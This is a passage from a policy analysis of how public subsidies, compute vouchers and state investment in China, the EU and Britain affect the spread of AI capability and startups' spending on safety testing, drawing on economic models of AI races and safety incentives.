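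UKRI runs a separate application route for the same national resource. In one call, it asks whether a project fits the programme, whether the computing would add value, and whether anyone has raised concerns about the project's compliance information. Only the last question could plausibly cover safety. An evaluator would need to see the compliance form to learn whether applicants must disclose, for example, that a model might have dangerous abilities.

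A successful applicant receives an offer letter with the terms and accepts them by logging in to the computing portal. This is a legally simple way to add a safety condition, since nobody can use the machines without accepting. But the condition would also be easy to ignore, because a researcher who wants to start a training job may accept the terms without telling the colleagues who would have to do the safety work.

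Another call offered small and medium-sized companies up to £400,000 of commercial cloud computing per project. According to the *Cloud access call* (2026), applications opened on 17 July and closed a week later, and successful firms would start in August. That schedule would have left officials little time to examine safety plans. They could still release the credits in stages and ask for test results before releasing the last of them.

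The cost of testing becomes a problem for smaller grants. Innovate UK's *Sovereign AI* funds early projects with total costs of £50,000 to £120,000. If an outside red-team test cost £20,000, it would take up a sixth of the largest project's budget and 40% of the smallest's. Requiring the same test of every recipient would leave some with too little money for the project. A funder could ask these firms for a short internal test and require the outside test only for systems that might cause serious harm.

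Britain has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, although British companies must comply with the Act when they offer models in the EU. A safety condition in a British programme would therefore be more likely to create a new duty than the same condition in an EU programme. Lack of expertise would not justify leaving one out, since the government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models.

Several British programmes mention safety only as a subject that applicants can choose. UKRI lists resistance to adversarial attacks and bias reduction as examples of suitable computing projects. The *Sovereign AI Strategic Assets Grants Programme*, which funds shared datasets and automated laboratories, has "AI Trust Integrity and Assurance" among its six focus areas. An applicant needs to fit only one area, so a company could propose a drug-discovery dataset and do no safety work. These options may attract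 startups that already work on safety, but an evaluator should not count them as a safety requirement for other applicants.

### Help with testing and compliance

European programmes offer some services that could make testing cheaper. The closest to a testing service is the EIC's catalogue of outside partners, whose offerings include legal advice and testing facilities. The EIC covers up to half the cost for eligible companies, so if a partner sold a red-team test for €40,000, an eligible startup could pay as little as €20,000.

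The catalogue covers every technology that the EIC funds, so "testing" may often mean trying out a battery or a medical device. AI startups can buy a severe-risk evaluation only if a partner offers one. Startups can instead use the help to find customers or investors, and a company under pressure to raise its next round may well prefer that.

AI Factories also offer a service called Data Labs. CORDIS's *Cooperation of Artificial Intelligence Factories and Factories Antennas* describes a call to connect these labs across Europe. They provide data for developing, testing and validating models, help to remove or disguise personal details, and give legal advice on using data. A hospital software startup could use a lab to obtain patient records without names and test its system on them. This would help with privacy and reliability, and the startup would not have to negotiate with hospitals itself.

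The labs supply the materials for a test, but the startup decides whether to run one. EuroHPC JU (2026) says the call will "promote trustworthiness and compliance", but a lab could do much of that through legal advice alone.

Through one of its research contracts, Britain's Sovereign AI unit is trying to buy a tool that companies' security chiefs could use to manage the risks of particular AI agents in particular settings, including cyber security risks. It would prefer the tool to be partly automated. If a supplier succeeds, the unit could give the tool to the startups that receive its computing power and require them to use it on their own agents. If it doesn't, the contract will mainly benefit the supplier and its customers, much like the Chinese subsidies for testing platforms.

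In its call for cooperation, the EU also asks for common indicators of how AI Factories affect the European AI industry. Numbers of users and GPU hours would be easy to collect. The organisers could also count how many startups tested their models, for which harms, and how many changed or delayed a release because of the results. If every AI Factory recorded these figures the same way from the start, the EU could compare startups before and after they received computing time. The current final reports may not allow this comparison.

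## Estimate how much public money speeds up and spreads AI capability

Public money changes AI capability only if startups build something different because of it. Nobody can observe what a startup would have built without the money, so every estimate of this effect, called additionality, depends on an assumption or on a comparison with similar firms that got no support.

Suppose a city pays part of the computing bill for three startups. One would have rented the same computing anyway, so the subsidy only saves it money. Another rents more computing and finishes its model sooner. The third could not have afforded to build a model without the subsidy, so the subsidy adds a developer to the market.

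Founders' accounts are weak evidence of public money's effect on AI capability. Fan reports in *How Shanghai is pairing policy and clustering to scale artificial intelligence* that Infinigence AI grew from seven employees to more than 200 in two years at the Shanghai Foundation Model Innovation Center. The company's chief executive, Xia Lixue, credits the growth less to subsidies than to having computing, suppliers and engineers in one district. Xia may be right, but the centre may also have attracted firms that would have grown quickly anywhere.

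### What Shanghai's computing vouchers add

Shanghai's AI measures of July 2025 provide 600 million yuan for compute vouchers, which pay up to 30% of a firm's rent. If every firm receives the full 30%, the pool supports 2 billion yuan of computing. Suppose the firms would have rented three quarters of that anyway. Then only 500 million yuan of the computing is new, and the city spends 1.20 yuan for each new yuan of it. In general,

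new computing = pool × (1 − share rented anyway) ÷ subsidy rate.

| Share rented anyway | New computing (million yuan) | City money per yuan of new computing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 0.60 yuan |
| 75% | 500 | 1.20 yuan |
| 90% | 200 | 3.00 yuan |

The three-quarters share is an assumption. It implies that a 30% price cut raises rentals by a third, from 1.5 billion to 2 billion yuan at full prices. This is a price elasticity of about 0.8, meaning that a 1% fall in price raises the amount rented by about 0.8%. With an elasticity of 0.5, the new computing would be worth about 330 million yuan, and with 1.5, about 830 million. An evaluator who knew how firms responded to earlier price changes could choose between these figures.

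The firms also save 450 million yuan on computing they would have rented anyway. They might spend it on engineers, marketing or more chips, so the voucher could still speed up development in ways that don't appear in computing records.

The 2 billion yuan figure is uncertain because the city and its districts can together cover up to 100% of the rent for up to a year, with priority for young and small firms. If the city paid its 30% and a district paid the rest, the pool would still support 2 billion yuan of computing, but the public would pay for all of it. If the city paid the whole rent alone, the pool would support only 600 million yuan. A larger share of that computing might be new, though, because very young firms can rarely afford much on their own.

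Shanghai's records can't show whether the voucher led firms to rent more computing. The sample audit in the city's 2026 application forms covers computing rented from January to March, before applications opened in May. Firms may have rented more because they expected the voucher, but the city does not ask what they would have rented without it.

A startup that can spend 1 million yuan a month would need 12 months to buy the 12 million yuan of computing required to train a model. With a voucher for 30% off, the same budget would buy 1.43 million yuan of computing a month, and the startup would finish in 8.4 months. This is close to the most it could gain, because cheaper computing doesn't shorten the time it takes to collect data or fix mistakes, and a startup that waits months for reimbursement has to pay the full price first.

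### Where Chinese government funds invest

*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) has the best data on state equity in Chinese AI. It traces money from 1,863 government funds through up to four layers of other funds to 45,419 companies. The government funds invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI firms from 2000 to 2023.

The Stanford summary's figures imply about $210 billion, which is too high. This may be because the $912 billion total for all sectors is described in the paper's data section as the funds' capital, and the researchers could not trace all of it to companies.

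Government funds invest more evenly across China than private funds do. Relative to where AI firms are located, government money is over-represented in poorer provinces and private money in richer ones. Some poorer provinces have almost no private venture capital, so a startup there may have no alternative to state funding. This is good reason to think government equity spreads AI development to new places. However, the two kinds of fund choose very similar industries, with four of the top five the same. AI accounts for 21% of private investment, so some state money probably goes to firms that private investors would have funded.

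Beraja and colleagues measure firms' output by counting their major AI software products. Before investment, government-backed firms had about one more product than comparable firms without venture capital, and privately backed firms had about three more. By the end of 2023, after adjusting for firms' age and earlier output, government-backed firms led by about six products and privately backed firms by about 14. Output grew by roughly 500% at government-backed firms and 400% at privately backed firms, but the government-backed firms started from a lower base.

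These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the money. The firms without venture capital come from the study's loose keyword list of 1.4 million companies, and many of them probably never looked for an investor. Fund managers also try to choose firms that will grow. Product counts are also a poor measure of capability, since a powerful model and a simple scheduling tool would each count once.

The paper also examines why private investors so often follow the state. Private money followed direct investments by a firm's local government 21 percentage points more often than it followed indirect investments by governments elsewhere. The gap was wider for firms with little software. The researchers conclude that private investors treat an official's choice of a firm as useful information, but acknowledge that investors may value the firm's political connections. Only about a fifth of the government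 funds' AI deals were direct, so most state investments probably attract less private money than the headline pattern suggests.

State funding may add little to what leading developers can build, even when the sums are large. State investors supplied 27% of DeepSeek's second funding round, about 28 billion yuan, but the company turned away at least one investor. If other investors would have bought the same shares, DeepSeek could have built nearly as much without the state's money.

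### What grants did for American energy startups

Research on the US Small Business Innovation Research programme comes much closer to measuring cause and effect. Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, studied companies that applied to the Department of Energy for these grants. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition without knowing how many would win. A separate office decided that number, usually one or two out of about ten.

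A firm just above the cutoff should therefore be much like a firm just below it, except that it received a grant. Economists call comparing these firms a regression discontinuity design. It is almost as if a lottery had assigned the grants among applicants of similar quality.

The early-stage grants, worth up to $150,000, had large effects. An earlier version of the research, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), reports that a grant raised a firm's chance of getting venture capital from 10% to 19%, and its chance of earning any revenue from 52% to 63%. A report for the department, *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019), found that winners also had about 19% more employees than they would have had without the grant.

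The later grants of up to $1 million did much less. NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, in which Howell reviews this work, reports no measurable effect except a small increase in patents. Almost 40% of the early-stage winners never applied for a later grant, and a disproportionate number of these firms already had venture capital. The weak result may therefore partly reflect which firms applied.

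Howell also tested whether investors treated the grant as a sign of quality, as Beraja and colleagues suggest for China. The officials' rankings did not predict which firms would succeed, so investors could learn little about a firm from its grant. The money most likely helped because firms used it to build and test prototypes they could show investors.

An early-stage grant was about as large as a typical Chinese compute voucher. The effect in the American results probably runs in the same direction for young AI startups with little money, but its size may differ.

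*The Effect of DOE SBIR Grants on Firm Outcomes* (Brown and Howell, 2018) reports that grants from the US Department of Energy did more to attract venture capital for hardware firms than for software firms. An AI startup may not need help with a prototype if it can show investors a demonstration built on an existing model, so a robotics startup might benefit more from public funding than a chatbot developer. The grants differed from computing vouchers, which usually refund part of a computing bill, because the department paid them in a lump sum and did not monitor how firms spent them.

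The grants also helped younger firms more, and each earlier award reduced the effect on patents by about 20%. Among larger firms that won repeatedly, public grants seemed to replace private investment. A city that gives the same companies a voucher every year should expect less new activity than one that looks for new applicants.

Even a perfect replication of this study would measure business success more than AI capability. A startup could hire staff and attract investors by selling somebody else's model, which would spread AI without making any model more capable.

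### When a model developer absorbs the subsidy

A voucher for using an AI model may benefit the company that sells access more than the startup that receives it. Xu and colleagues examine this in a theoretical model, first circulated in 2025 and revised in November 2026. In it, a developer sells access to its AI model to a customer, who adapts it for a product, and a rival developer arrives later.

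The established developer chooses a high or low fee and how open to be, meaning how much information, tooling and legal freedom it gives to others. Openness makes its model cheaper to adapt but can also help the customer switch to the rival. As the customer uses the established developer's model, it gains experience that is useful only with that model, which makes switching less attractive.

When this experience is valuable enough, the developer charges the low fee at first to encourage use and keep the customer for later. A subsidy can make this strategy less profitable than charging the high fee from the start. In the paper's numerical example, the low fee is 0.8 per unit of use, the high fee is 2.5 and the subsidy is 0.5. If the subsidy causes the developer to switch to the high fee, the customer pays 2.0 per unit after the subsidy is deducted, compared with 0.8 without a subsidy.

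The developer also becomes less open, so adapting its model costs more. The customer does less with the model and earns less, and consumers lose too. The developer's profit rises, but total welfare falls even without counting what the government spent.

This happens only for a range of values. When experience matters less, a small subsidy can instead lead the developer to become fully open, which benefits the customer, consumers and both developers before counting the public cost. Outside these two ranges, the developer keeps its strategy. The customer then keeps the discount because the model allows only two fees. Real developers can take part of a subsidy by raising prices by smaller amounts.

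The theory fits China's model vouchers better than its compute vouchers, because it concerns payments for using a model. Some model vouchers pay half the bill, so a developer could double its price and leave the customer paying the same as before the subsidy. Competition makes this difficult when dozens of companies sell similar models, but it would be easier where a startup has already built its product around one supplier. A city could check for this by comparing the prices developers charge voucher users with prices for similar customers elsewhere, and by watching for new restrictions on how customers may adapt the model.

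*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) gives a different result for subsidies that go to the model developer. In its model, cheaper computing ultimately benefits consumers, but the benefit justifies the public cost only if computing and data preparation are already fairly cheap. Funders usually subsidise computing because it is expensive, so their subsidies may not meet this condition.

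### Similar models, lower prices and more downloads

China's AI industry has spread AI capability very quickly since 2023. Wang describes a "Hundred Model War", in which dozens of companies released nearly identical language models and then competed on price. Government money may have contributed to each of the trends below, but none of the figures measures its effect.

| Figure | How subsidies may have contributed | Why the figure can't show their effect |
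|---|---|---|
| At least 130 large language models by mid-2023, about 40% of the world total | State funds invested in some developers | ChatGPT started the race, and rich companies such as Alibaba and Tencent joined it |
| Prices for calling a model down by more than 90% | State capital may have kept loss-making sellers in business | Better software and ordinary competition also lower prices |
| 536.7 trillion tokens processed on public clouds in the first half of 2025, nearly five times the total for 2024 | Vouchers make models cheaper to use | Use also rises when models improve, and Shanghai's current vouchers came later |
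| About 41% of downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in March 2026 | Some developers had state investors | Anyone can download these models without a subsidy, and one user can download a model many times |

The national AI fund began in January 2025, so it cannot have caused the wave of models in 2023. Older guidance funds could have, and officials' public enthusiasm for AI may have encouraged private investors even where no state money was involved.

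Wang argues that concentrated funding advanced parts of the industry further than they would otherwise have gone. Wang bases this on interviews with investors and people in the industry, and on the electric car industry, where hundreds of subsidised firms failed but the survivors became strong exporters. The argument is plausible, but the essay has no comparison group. An evaluator could compare Chinese cities that introduced vouchers at different times and check whether local firms' use of AI rose earlier in the cities that started first.

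Vouchers probably affect downloads the least. Xu and colleagues cite a count of more than 150,000 published models that other developers derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. Alibaba could afford to release Qwen without a city's help. Vouchers may have helped some Chinese startups adapt it, but many of the derivatives could come from developers who never received Chinese public money.

The form of support may also affect which models spread. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026), a study of public computing programmes for scientists, finds that scientists with computing credits used models with downloadable weights less often and were no more likely to work with AI at all. Scientists with direct access to public computing infrastructure used such models more. These are correlations, and startups may behave differently. If the pattern held for them, credits would mostly spread access to commercial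 services, while public clusters would spread models that firms can modify.

### Idle data centres

Unused computing is the clearest sign that public money does not automatically increase AI capability. *全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026) cites official research showing that China's AI computing centres supplied 3.8 billion card-hours (one card-hour is one AI chip available for one hour) in 2025, of which customers used 1.4 billion, or 36.8%.

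The 3.8 billion card-hours are equivalent to only about 430,000 chips running all year. By the same article's estimate, one Chinese manufacturer can make about 2.6 million AI chips a year, so the official figure probably leaves out many chips, perhaps including those in large companies' own clusters. Alibaba's chief executive said hardly any of the chips in its cloud division were idle.

"Utilisation" can also mean several things. 观察者网's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026) lists five, including the share of racks with equipment in them, how heavily the chips are used and how much of the computing earns money. It describes a centre in western China that had filled fewer than half its racks and used less than 30% of the capacity of its installed servers. Less than 15% of the centre's planned capacity was therefore in use, but a report could truthfully give any of the three percentages as its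 utilisation.

*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China and calls the assumption that the centres are empty "lazy", but many of the buildings could still be idle. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) reports a shortage of advanced computing alongside unused lower-grade capacity, which has incompatible software and is poorly matched with customers. A Shanghai computing executive also said at an industry conference in November 2026 that surplus and shortage existed together, according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*.

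Local governments bear some responsibility for the surplus of computing power. 赛格大道 writes that officials' targets reward investment, the number of racks and theoretical computing power, while AI companies care about chip time and running costs. But idle computing centres are evidence only about construction subsidies. Vouchers may reduce the waste by helping startups rent unused chips.

Because of the shortage, the effect of the additional 500 million yuan in Shanghai depends on which chips the startups rent. If they rented idle chips, China would use more computing in total. If they wanted advanced chips that were already fully booked, they would take them from other customers or push up prices. An evaluator who looked only at the subsidised firms would then find an increase in computing even though the national total had not risen. Because older chips suit small models better than the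 largest training runs, using idle capacity would probably do more to spread AI capability than to improve the best systems.

### How faster diffusion could affect risk

More developers means more chances for a serious mistake. If each of ten firms had a 1% chance of releasing a very harmful system in a given year, and the chances were independent, the probability that at least one would do so would be about 10%. With 300 firms, it would be about 95%. The chances are not independent for firms that build on the same model, because one flaw could affect them all and thorough testing by their supplier could protect them all. Cheaper access also helps criminals, including those who would never qualify for a voucher.

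The startup that trained its model in 8.4 months instead of 12 could use the 3.6 months it saved to test the model, or release it that much earlier. An early release would leave less time for testing, and would also give regulators and the companies that attackers might target with the model less time to prepare. Competition may push firms towards releasing early.

But diffusion also increases the number of people who can find faults. If each outside tester had a 2% chance of noticing a particular flaw, 50 independent testers would have about a 64% chance of finding it. Universities and small security firms can examine a model closely when its weights are public. Cheap models can also help organisations with few staff check their software for weaknesses or detect fraud.

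Finding a flaw is useful only if somebody can fix it. A developer can fix a model on its own servers for every customer, but it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. More testers therefore help most with faults that developers can repair after release, such as wrong answers or leaks of customer data. They help less with abilities that could cause severe harm the first time someone misuses them.

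The risk also depends on how much the subsidy adds to the AI people can already get. If a model is free to download, a determined attacker can use it without a voucher, while a hospital with no AI engineers may need help to run it. Subsidising the hospital would probably add more defensive use than danger. The risk is probably higher when a startup uses public computing to train a model with new abilities, because neither outside testers nor defenders have had time to study those abilities. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator needs to know which models the subsidised firms used or trained, and whether similar abilities were already public.

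## Work out how a subsidy changes spending on safety

A startup that receives public money may do more safety work, less, or the same amount as before. An evaluator can use economic models to work out which costs and incentives decide this, and therefore what to look for in the startup's records.

### How much safety work a firm wants

In Tsoy's model of one AI supplier and *m* competing firms, the supplier decides how much safety training to do and agrees on a fee with each firm. Each firm then decides how much safety training to add and how much to sell. Tsoy measures safety training by the number of training examples.

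Accidents, such as a chatbot giving a customer unqualified legal advice, cost a firm money through penalties and lost reputation. More training makes accidents rarer, but each extra example helps less than the one before. The firm chooses the number of examples, *k*, that minimises the sum of its accident and training costs:

total cost = A*b*/*k*<sup>β</sup> + λ*k*.

At the best *k*, one more example saves exactly what it costs. Solving for *k* gives the level of safety work the firm wants:

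*k* = (β*b*A/λ)<sup>1/(1+β)</sup>.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| λ | What the firm pays for one more example |
| *b* | The accident cost per unit sold that training can reduce |
| β | How fast accidents fall with training (if β = 1, twice the examples means half the avoidable accidents) |
| A | How much profit the firm loses when its cost per unit rises slightly |

Tsoy derives A from the state of the market:

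A = 2(2 + γ(*m* − 2))*Mq* / [(2 − γ)(2 + γ(*m* − 1))], where *q* = (1 − *a* − *w*) / (2 + γ(*m* − 1)).

*M* is the size of the market, and *q* is roughly what each firm sells per unit of market size. γ measures how similar the firms' products are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (interchangeable). *w* is the cost of running the AI model for each unit sold, and *a* is the firm's other costs per unit, including the cost of accidents that no amount of training would prevent. Costs are scaled so that customers buy nothing at a price of 1.

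A firm with large sales has a high A, because a fault in its product affects more customers. It therefore wants more safety training than a small firm with the same product.

### A safety subsidy and a general subsidy

A city could pay for safety work, which lowers λ, or it could make the whole business cheaper to run, which lowers *a* + *w*. The table compares these two subsidies for two firms with β = 1, γ = 0.5 and *a* + *w* = 0.4. These inputs are illustrative, not estimates for any real industry. The last two columns apply Tsoy's formulas to sales and to accidents that training could have prevented.

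| Change | Safety work each firm wants | Total sales | Avoidable accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| City pays half the cost of safety work | +41% | No change | −29% |
| General subsidy cuts *a* + *w* to 0.3 | +8% | +17% | +8% |
| The same general subsidy, and three more firms enter | −11% | +82% | About double |

The general subsidy raises safety work by 8% because each firm sells more and has more to lose from a fault. But sales rise faster than safety work, so accidents also rise by 8%. An evaluator who looked only at safety budgets would think the subsidy had reduced harm. Individual customers are slightly better off because the accident rate per unit sold falls by about 7%.

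If the subsidy also raises the number of firms from two to five, each firm sells less and wants about 11% less safety work than before the subsidy. This assumes the market size *M* stays fixed. If the new firms brought in about 25% more customers, each firm would want as much safety work as before.

The safety subsidy does better on every measure, but it replaces some private spending. Suppose a firm used to spend 100,000 yuan on safety work. When the city pays half, the firm buys work worth about 141,000 yuan, and each side pays about 71,000. The city's 71,000 yuan buys only about 41,000 yuan of new work, and the other 29,000 or so replaces money the firm would have spent anyway (the figures are rounded). This crowding out occurs for any value of β.

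The 41% figure also depends on β, which is hard to measure. It would be 59% if β were 0.5 and 26% if β were 2. The response to a subsidy should be larger when safety training keeps exposing new faults than when the first few hundred examples fix most of them.

A compute voucher can do a little of both, because safety training uses computing too. If computing makes up a fifth of the cost of safety work and a voucher pays half the computing bill, λ falls by 10% and each firm wants about 5% more safety work.

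### Why a firm cuts back when its supplier does more

The formula for *k* gives the total amount of training a firm wants its product to have, including whatever the supplier has already done. The firm adds only the difference:

firm's own work = *k* − *n*<sup>ρ</sup>, or zero if the supplier has done enough.

Here *n* is the number of the supplier's examples, and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how useful they are for the firm's own product. Suppose a travel agency wants its chatbot to have the equivalent of 1,000 examples about travel, and ρ is 0.5.

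| Supplier's examples | Worth to the agency | Agency adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 640,000 | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 1,440,000 | 1,200 | 0 | 1,200 |

A subsidy that took the supplier from 250,000 to 640,000 examples would save the agency money without making its chatbot any safer. Total safety rises only after the agency has stopped doing its own safety work. Tsoy therefore finds that a funder should subsidise the firms if they do some safety work themselves, and the supplier if they do none. Many startups that spend model vouchers probably do no safety work of their own.

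The same reasoning applies to an incubator that gives its startups free test data. A startup that already planned to collect similar data can collect less. A discount on each further test avoids this problem, because the startup gets the discount only by running more tests.

Firms that build on freely downloadable models have to do more of the safety work themselves if the model comes without safety training. In Tsoy's extension to such models, each firm does as much safety training as it wants, but nobody benefits from a supplier that would have done more.

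Whether firms need a subsidy for ordinary safety depends on the market. Competition pushes them to do more safety work than would maximise the industry's combined profit, because a safer product takes customers from rivals. In the two-firm example, the best level of safety work for companies and customers together is about 15% above what each firm chooses. With five firms, the gap is only about 4%. Neither figure counts customer harm that firms don't pay for, which could make the gap larger.

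### What Tsoy's model leaves out

Tsoy assumes that the firms are alike and that using AI doesn't let one of them drive the others out of business. A subsidy that favours one firm could make both assumptions false. Leaving out catastrophic risk is a more serious problem, because a funder can't assume that firms would respond the same way to a discount on severe-risk evaluations.

Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that customers punish a company whose product harms them, which adds market pressure to the pressure of legal liability. Market pressure is much weaker when an accident mainly harms other people. A travel agency loses bookings if its chatbot gives bad advice, but the victims of a cyberattack may never have heard of the company whose model helped the attacker. In Tsoy's terms, *b* would then be close to zero for the firm even though the harm is large.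 The firm may be unwilling to pay for the tests even at half price, so making them cheaper would have little effect.

### How the number of competitors affects a race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) study severe risk with a model in which *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winning team's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

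A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. If *e* is 1, a team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how able anyone is, including itself. If a team with safety *s* cuts it slightly, each unit of the cut raises its chance of winning by 1/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases the cut only adds danger. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, so each team chooses

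*s* = μ/(*en*), or complete safety if this is more than 1.

Safety falls as more teams join because each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous. The paper also covers teams that know only their own ability and teams that know everyone's. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas, when *e* is 1.

| What teams know | 2 teams, μ = 1 | 5 teams, μ = 1 | 2 teams, μ = 10 | 5 teams, μ = 10 |
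|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own ability | 67% | 83% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's ability | 67% | 83% | 10% | 22% |

A high μ means that ability matters far more than cutting corners, so the risk is much lower. Extra teams can even reduce the risk when each team knows only its own ability, because only weak teams then cut corners, and with five teams the winner is less likely to be weak. AI companies publish benchmark scores and study each other's products, so their situation is probably closer to the last row, where more competitors always increase the risk.

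The exact percentages matter little, because nobody can measure μ or *e* for real companies. The modelled race also happens only once, with a single winner and no regulator, whereas real developers release one AI system after another and can learn from mistakes that aren't disastrous.

### When public money adds a racer

Most startups that receive vouchers aren't in this race. A company that adapts someone else's model for use in hotels won't make a leading developer hurry. Public money adds a competitor only if the recipient is trying to build one of the most capable systems and couldn't do so without the money. DeepSeek is in the race, but it would probably be there without the state's money. The EUROPA consortium is more likely to be a competitor added by public money, because it depends on free public computing to train a very large model. It's uncertain whether the consortium can get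 close enough to the leaders to worry them.

The gap in ability between competitors matters as much as their number. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when teams know everyone's ability, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, the enmity between teams. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.6, the chance of disaster is 40%. A subsidy that helped the second team halve the gap would raise that chance to 70%, and one that helped the leader extend its lead to 0.9 would cut it to 10%. Subsidizing the fifth-place team would not change the chance of disaster unless that team reached second place.

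*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* finds that when better performance makes safety much harder to achieve, subsidising the more productive developer is safer than subsidising its rival. However, in the paper's example with the strongest trade-off between performance and safety, giving no subsidy was safer still. A very large subsidy to one developer can make disaster very unlikely, because its rivals give up competing and it can spend freely on safety. This result assumes that the developer gains nothing from a more capable system once it is sure to win.

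The paper's result on cheaper computing for everyone also depends on how strong this trade-off is. Suppose performance and safety both improve with the square root of the computing spent on them, and each developer doubles the computing it spends on each. If a 1% gain in performance makes safety 0.5% worse, the odds of avoiding a disaster improve by about 19%. If it makes safety 1.5% worse, the odds fall by about 16%. An evaluator would therefore want to know whether a developer's safety methods keep up as its models grow.

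### When public money relieves pressure

Extra resources can make an AI race safer if there are few competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In this model, giving every firm more resources always brings powerful AI sooner. It also lowers the risk of catastrophe if the number of firms is below a critical level, but raises that risk if the number is above it.

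Beyond the critical number of competitors, building the technology is no longer worthwhile for the firms themselves. They race anyway because a disaster caused by a rival would harm them whether or not they took part, the researchers told UChicago Harris (2026). The researchers suggest both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. They also see a case for a public project that puts safety before speed, since private firms might slow down in response. The EU's Frontier AI Grand Challenge would be such a project only if its organisers valued safety above beating the best existing models.

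In this theory, more firms share a fixed pool of resources, as when startups compete for the same scarce chips. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, instead assumes each new lab has its own computing, which is closer to a government building a supercomputer for a national developer. In Gan's starting scenario, three labs put half their computing into capability research and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. The chance is 53% with two labs and 81% with four. If every extra lab adds its own danger, each may race less hard as the number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

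Gan's results also suggest that funders should be cautious about requiring safety work. When every lab has to raise safety from 5% to 25% of its computing, the risk falls only from 75% to 54%, because the labs also raise capability research from 50% to 75%, leaving nothing for customers. Real startups probably wouldn't go that far, since they need income from customers and Gan's labs don't. Still, a funder should check whether a recipient that does more testing also speeds up its next model. Requiring safety work from one recipient reduces risk much less than requiring it from every lab, since rivals slow down only partly in response.

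### An experiment on falling behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 participants in a simple race and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately, but they increased the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

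The researchers had predicted that players would choose safety more often at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that when a player was level with the rival and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the rival had just played unsafe. Players who were behind also took more risks, though the evidence for this was weaker and depended on which other factors the analysis included.

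A subsidy that helps a struggling startup catch up might therefore make that startup more careful and the firm it catches less careful. But the pattern is weak evidence about companies. The researchers found it only after their main predictions failed, and the players risked their own winnings, whereas a startup can also put other people at risk.

### Cash for firms that can't afford tests

In Tsoy's model, firms can always pay for safety work that would save them money, but real startups often can't. Trout lists financial distress among the conditions that distort how much care firms take. Public money could help such startups pay for this work even if it came with no safety requirements.

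Suppose a startup has 1 million yuan. A new feature would cost 900,000 and earn 1.5 million. An outside red-team test would cost 200,000 and prevent expected losses of 260,000. Both are worth buying, but the startup can afford only one and chooses the feature. With a grant of 200,000 yuan, it could pay for both.

But the startup may have more profitable uses for the grant. If a marketing campaign would cost 200,000 yuan and earn 400,000, the startup will spend the grant on marketing. It will pay for the test only when it has run out of better investments, which may take years for a young firm. It would pay for a severe-risk evaluation even later, because most of the losses the evaluation prevents would fall on other people.

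The American energy startups that Howell studied seem to have spent their grants on prototypes that could attract investors. General funding therefore seems most likely to pay for safety work when customers or investors already ask for it.

### Public backing and the fear of failure

A startup that expects the government to rescue it has less reason to prevent accidents, a problem Trout calls "charity hazard". In Tsoy's model, if the government covered half of a firm's accident costs, *b* would halve. With β = 1, the firm would then want 29% less safety work, which would cancel the benefit of halving λ.

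But public money can also give a startup more to lose. Suppose a company with 20 million yuan in assets has a 5% chance of causing 400 million yuan of harm. The expected harm is 20 million yuan, but the company can't pay more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only 1 million. A test that halved the chance of the accident would reduce the expected harm by 10 million yuan but the company's expected loss by only 500,000, so the company wouldn't buy the test if it cost 600,000.

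If a state fund then invested 20 million yuan, the company would have 40 million to lose. The test would be worth 1 million yuan to the company, so it would have reason to pay for it. But if the company expected the state to cover half its losses, the test's value would fall back to 500,000 yuan. The result also depends on the form of support. Equity that stays in the company adds to what it can lose, but a compute voucher doesn't, because the company has already spent the money on computing.

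Few small startups can expect a rescue. A city that supports hundreds of firms can let one fail, and Shenzhen has closed funds and taken back money. A company that officials have promoted as a national champion has more reason to expect one. In China, founders may also be personally liable if they miss an investor's deadline, so they may fear a late product more than an accident.

### Officials who fear a scandal

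An official who has publicly supported a startup could be embarrassed if its AI caused harm. The official might therefore ask about safety before paying, or cut off a careless company. The startup would then lose its public funding as well as its customers after an accident. If this added loss doubled *b*, the company would want 41% more safety work under the same assumptions as before.

Fear of blame best motivates officials to prevent harms that the public would notice quickly and connect to them, such as forbidden content and leaks of customer data. A model that could help with a cyberattack may cause no visible problem for years, and by then the official may have moved to another post. Officials who fear blame may also prefer not to know about problems. They could discourage startups from reporting incidents, because a written report would show that the government had received a warning.

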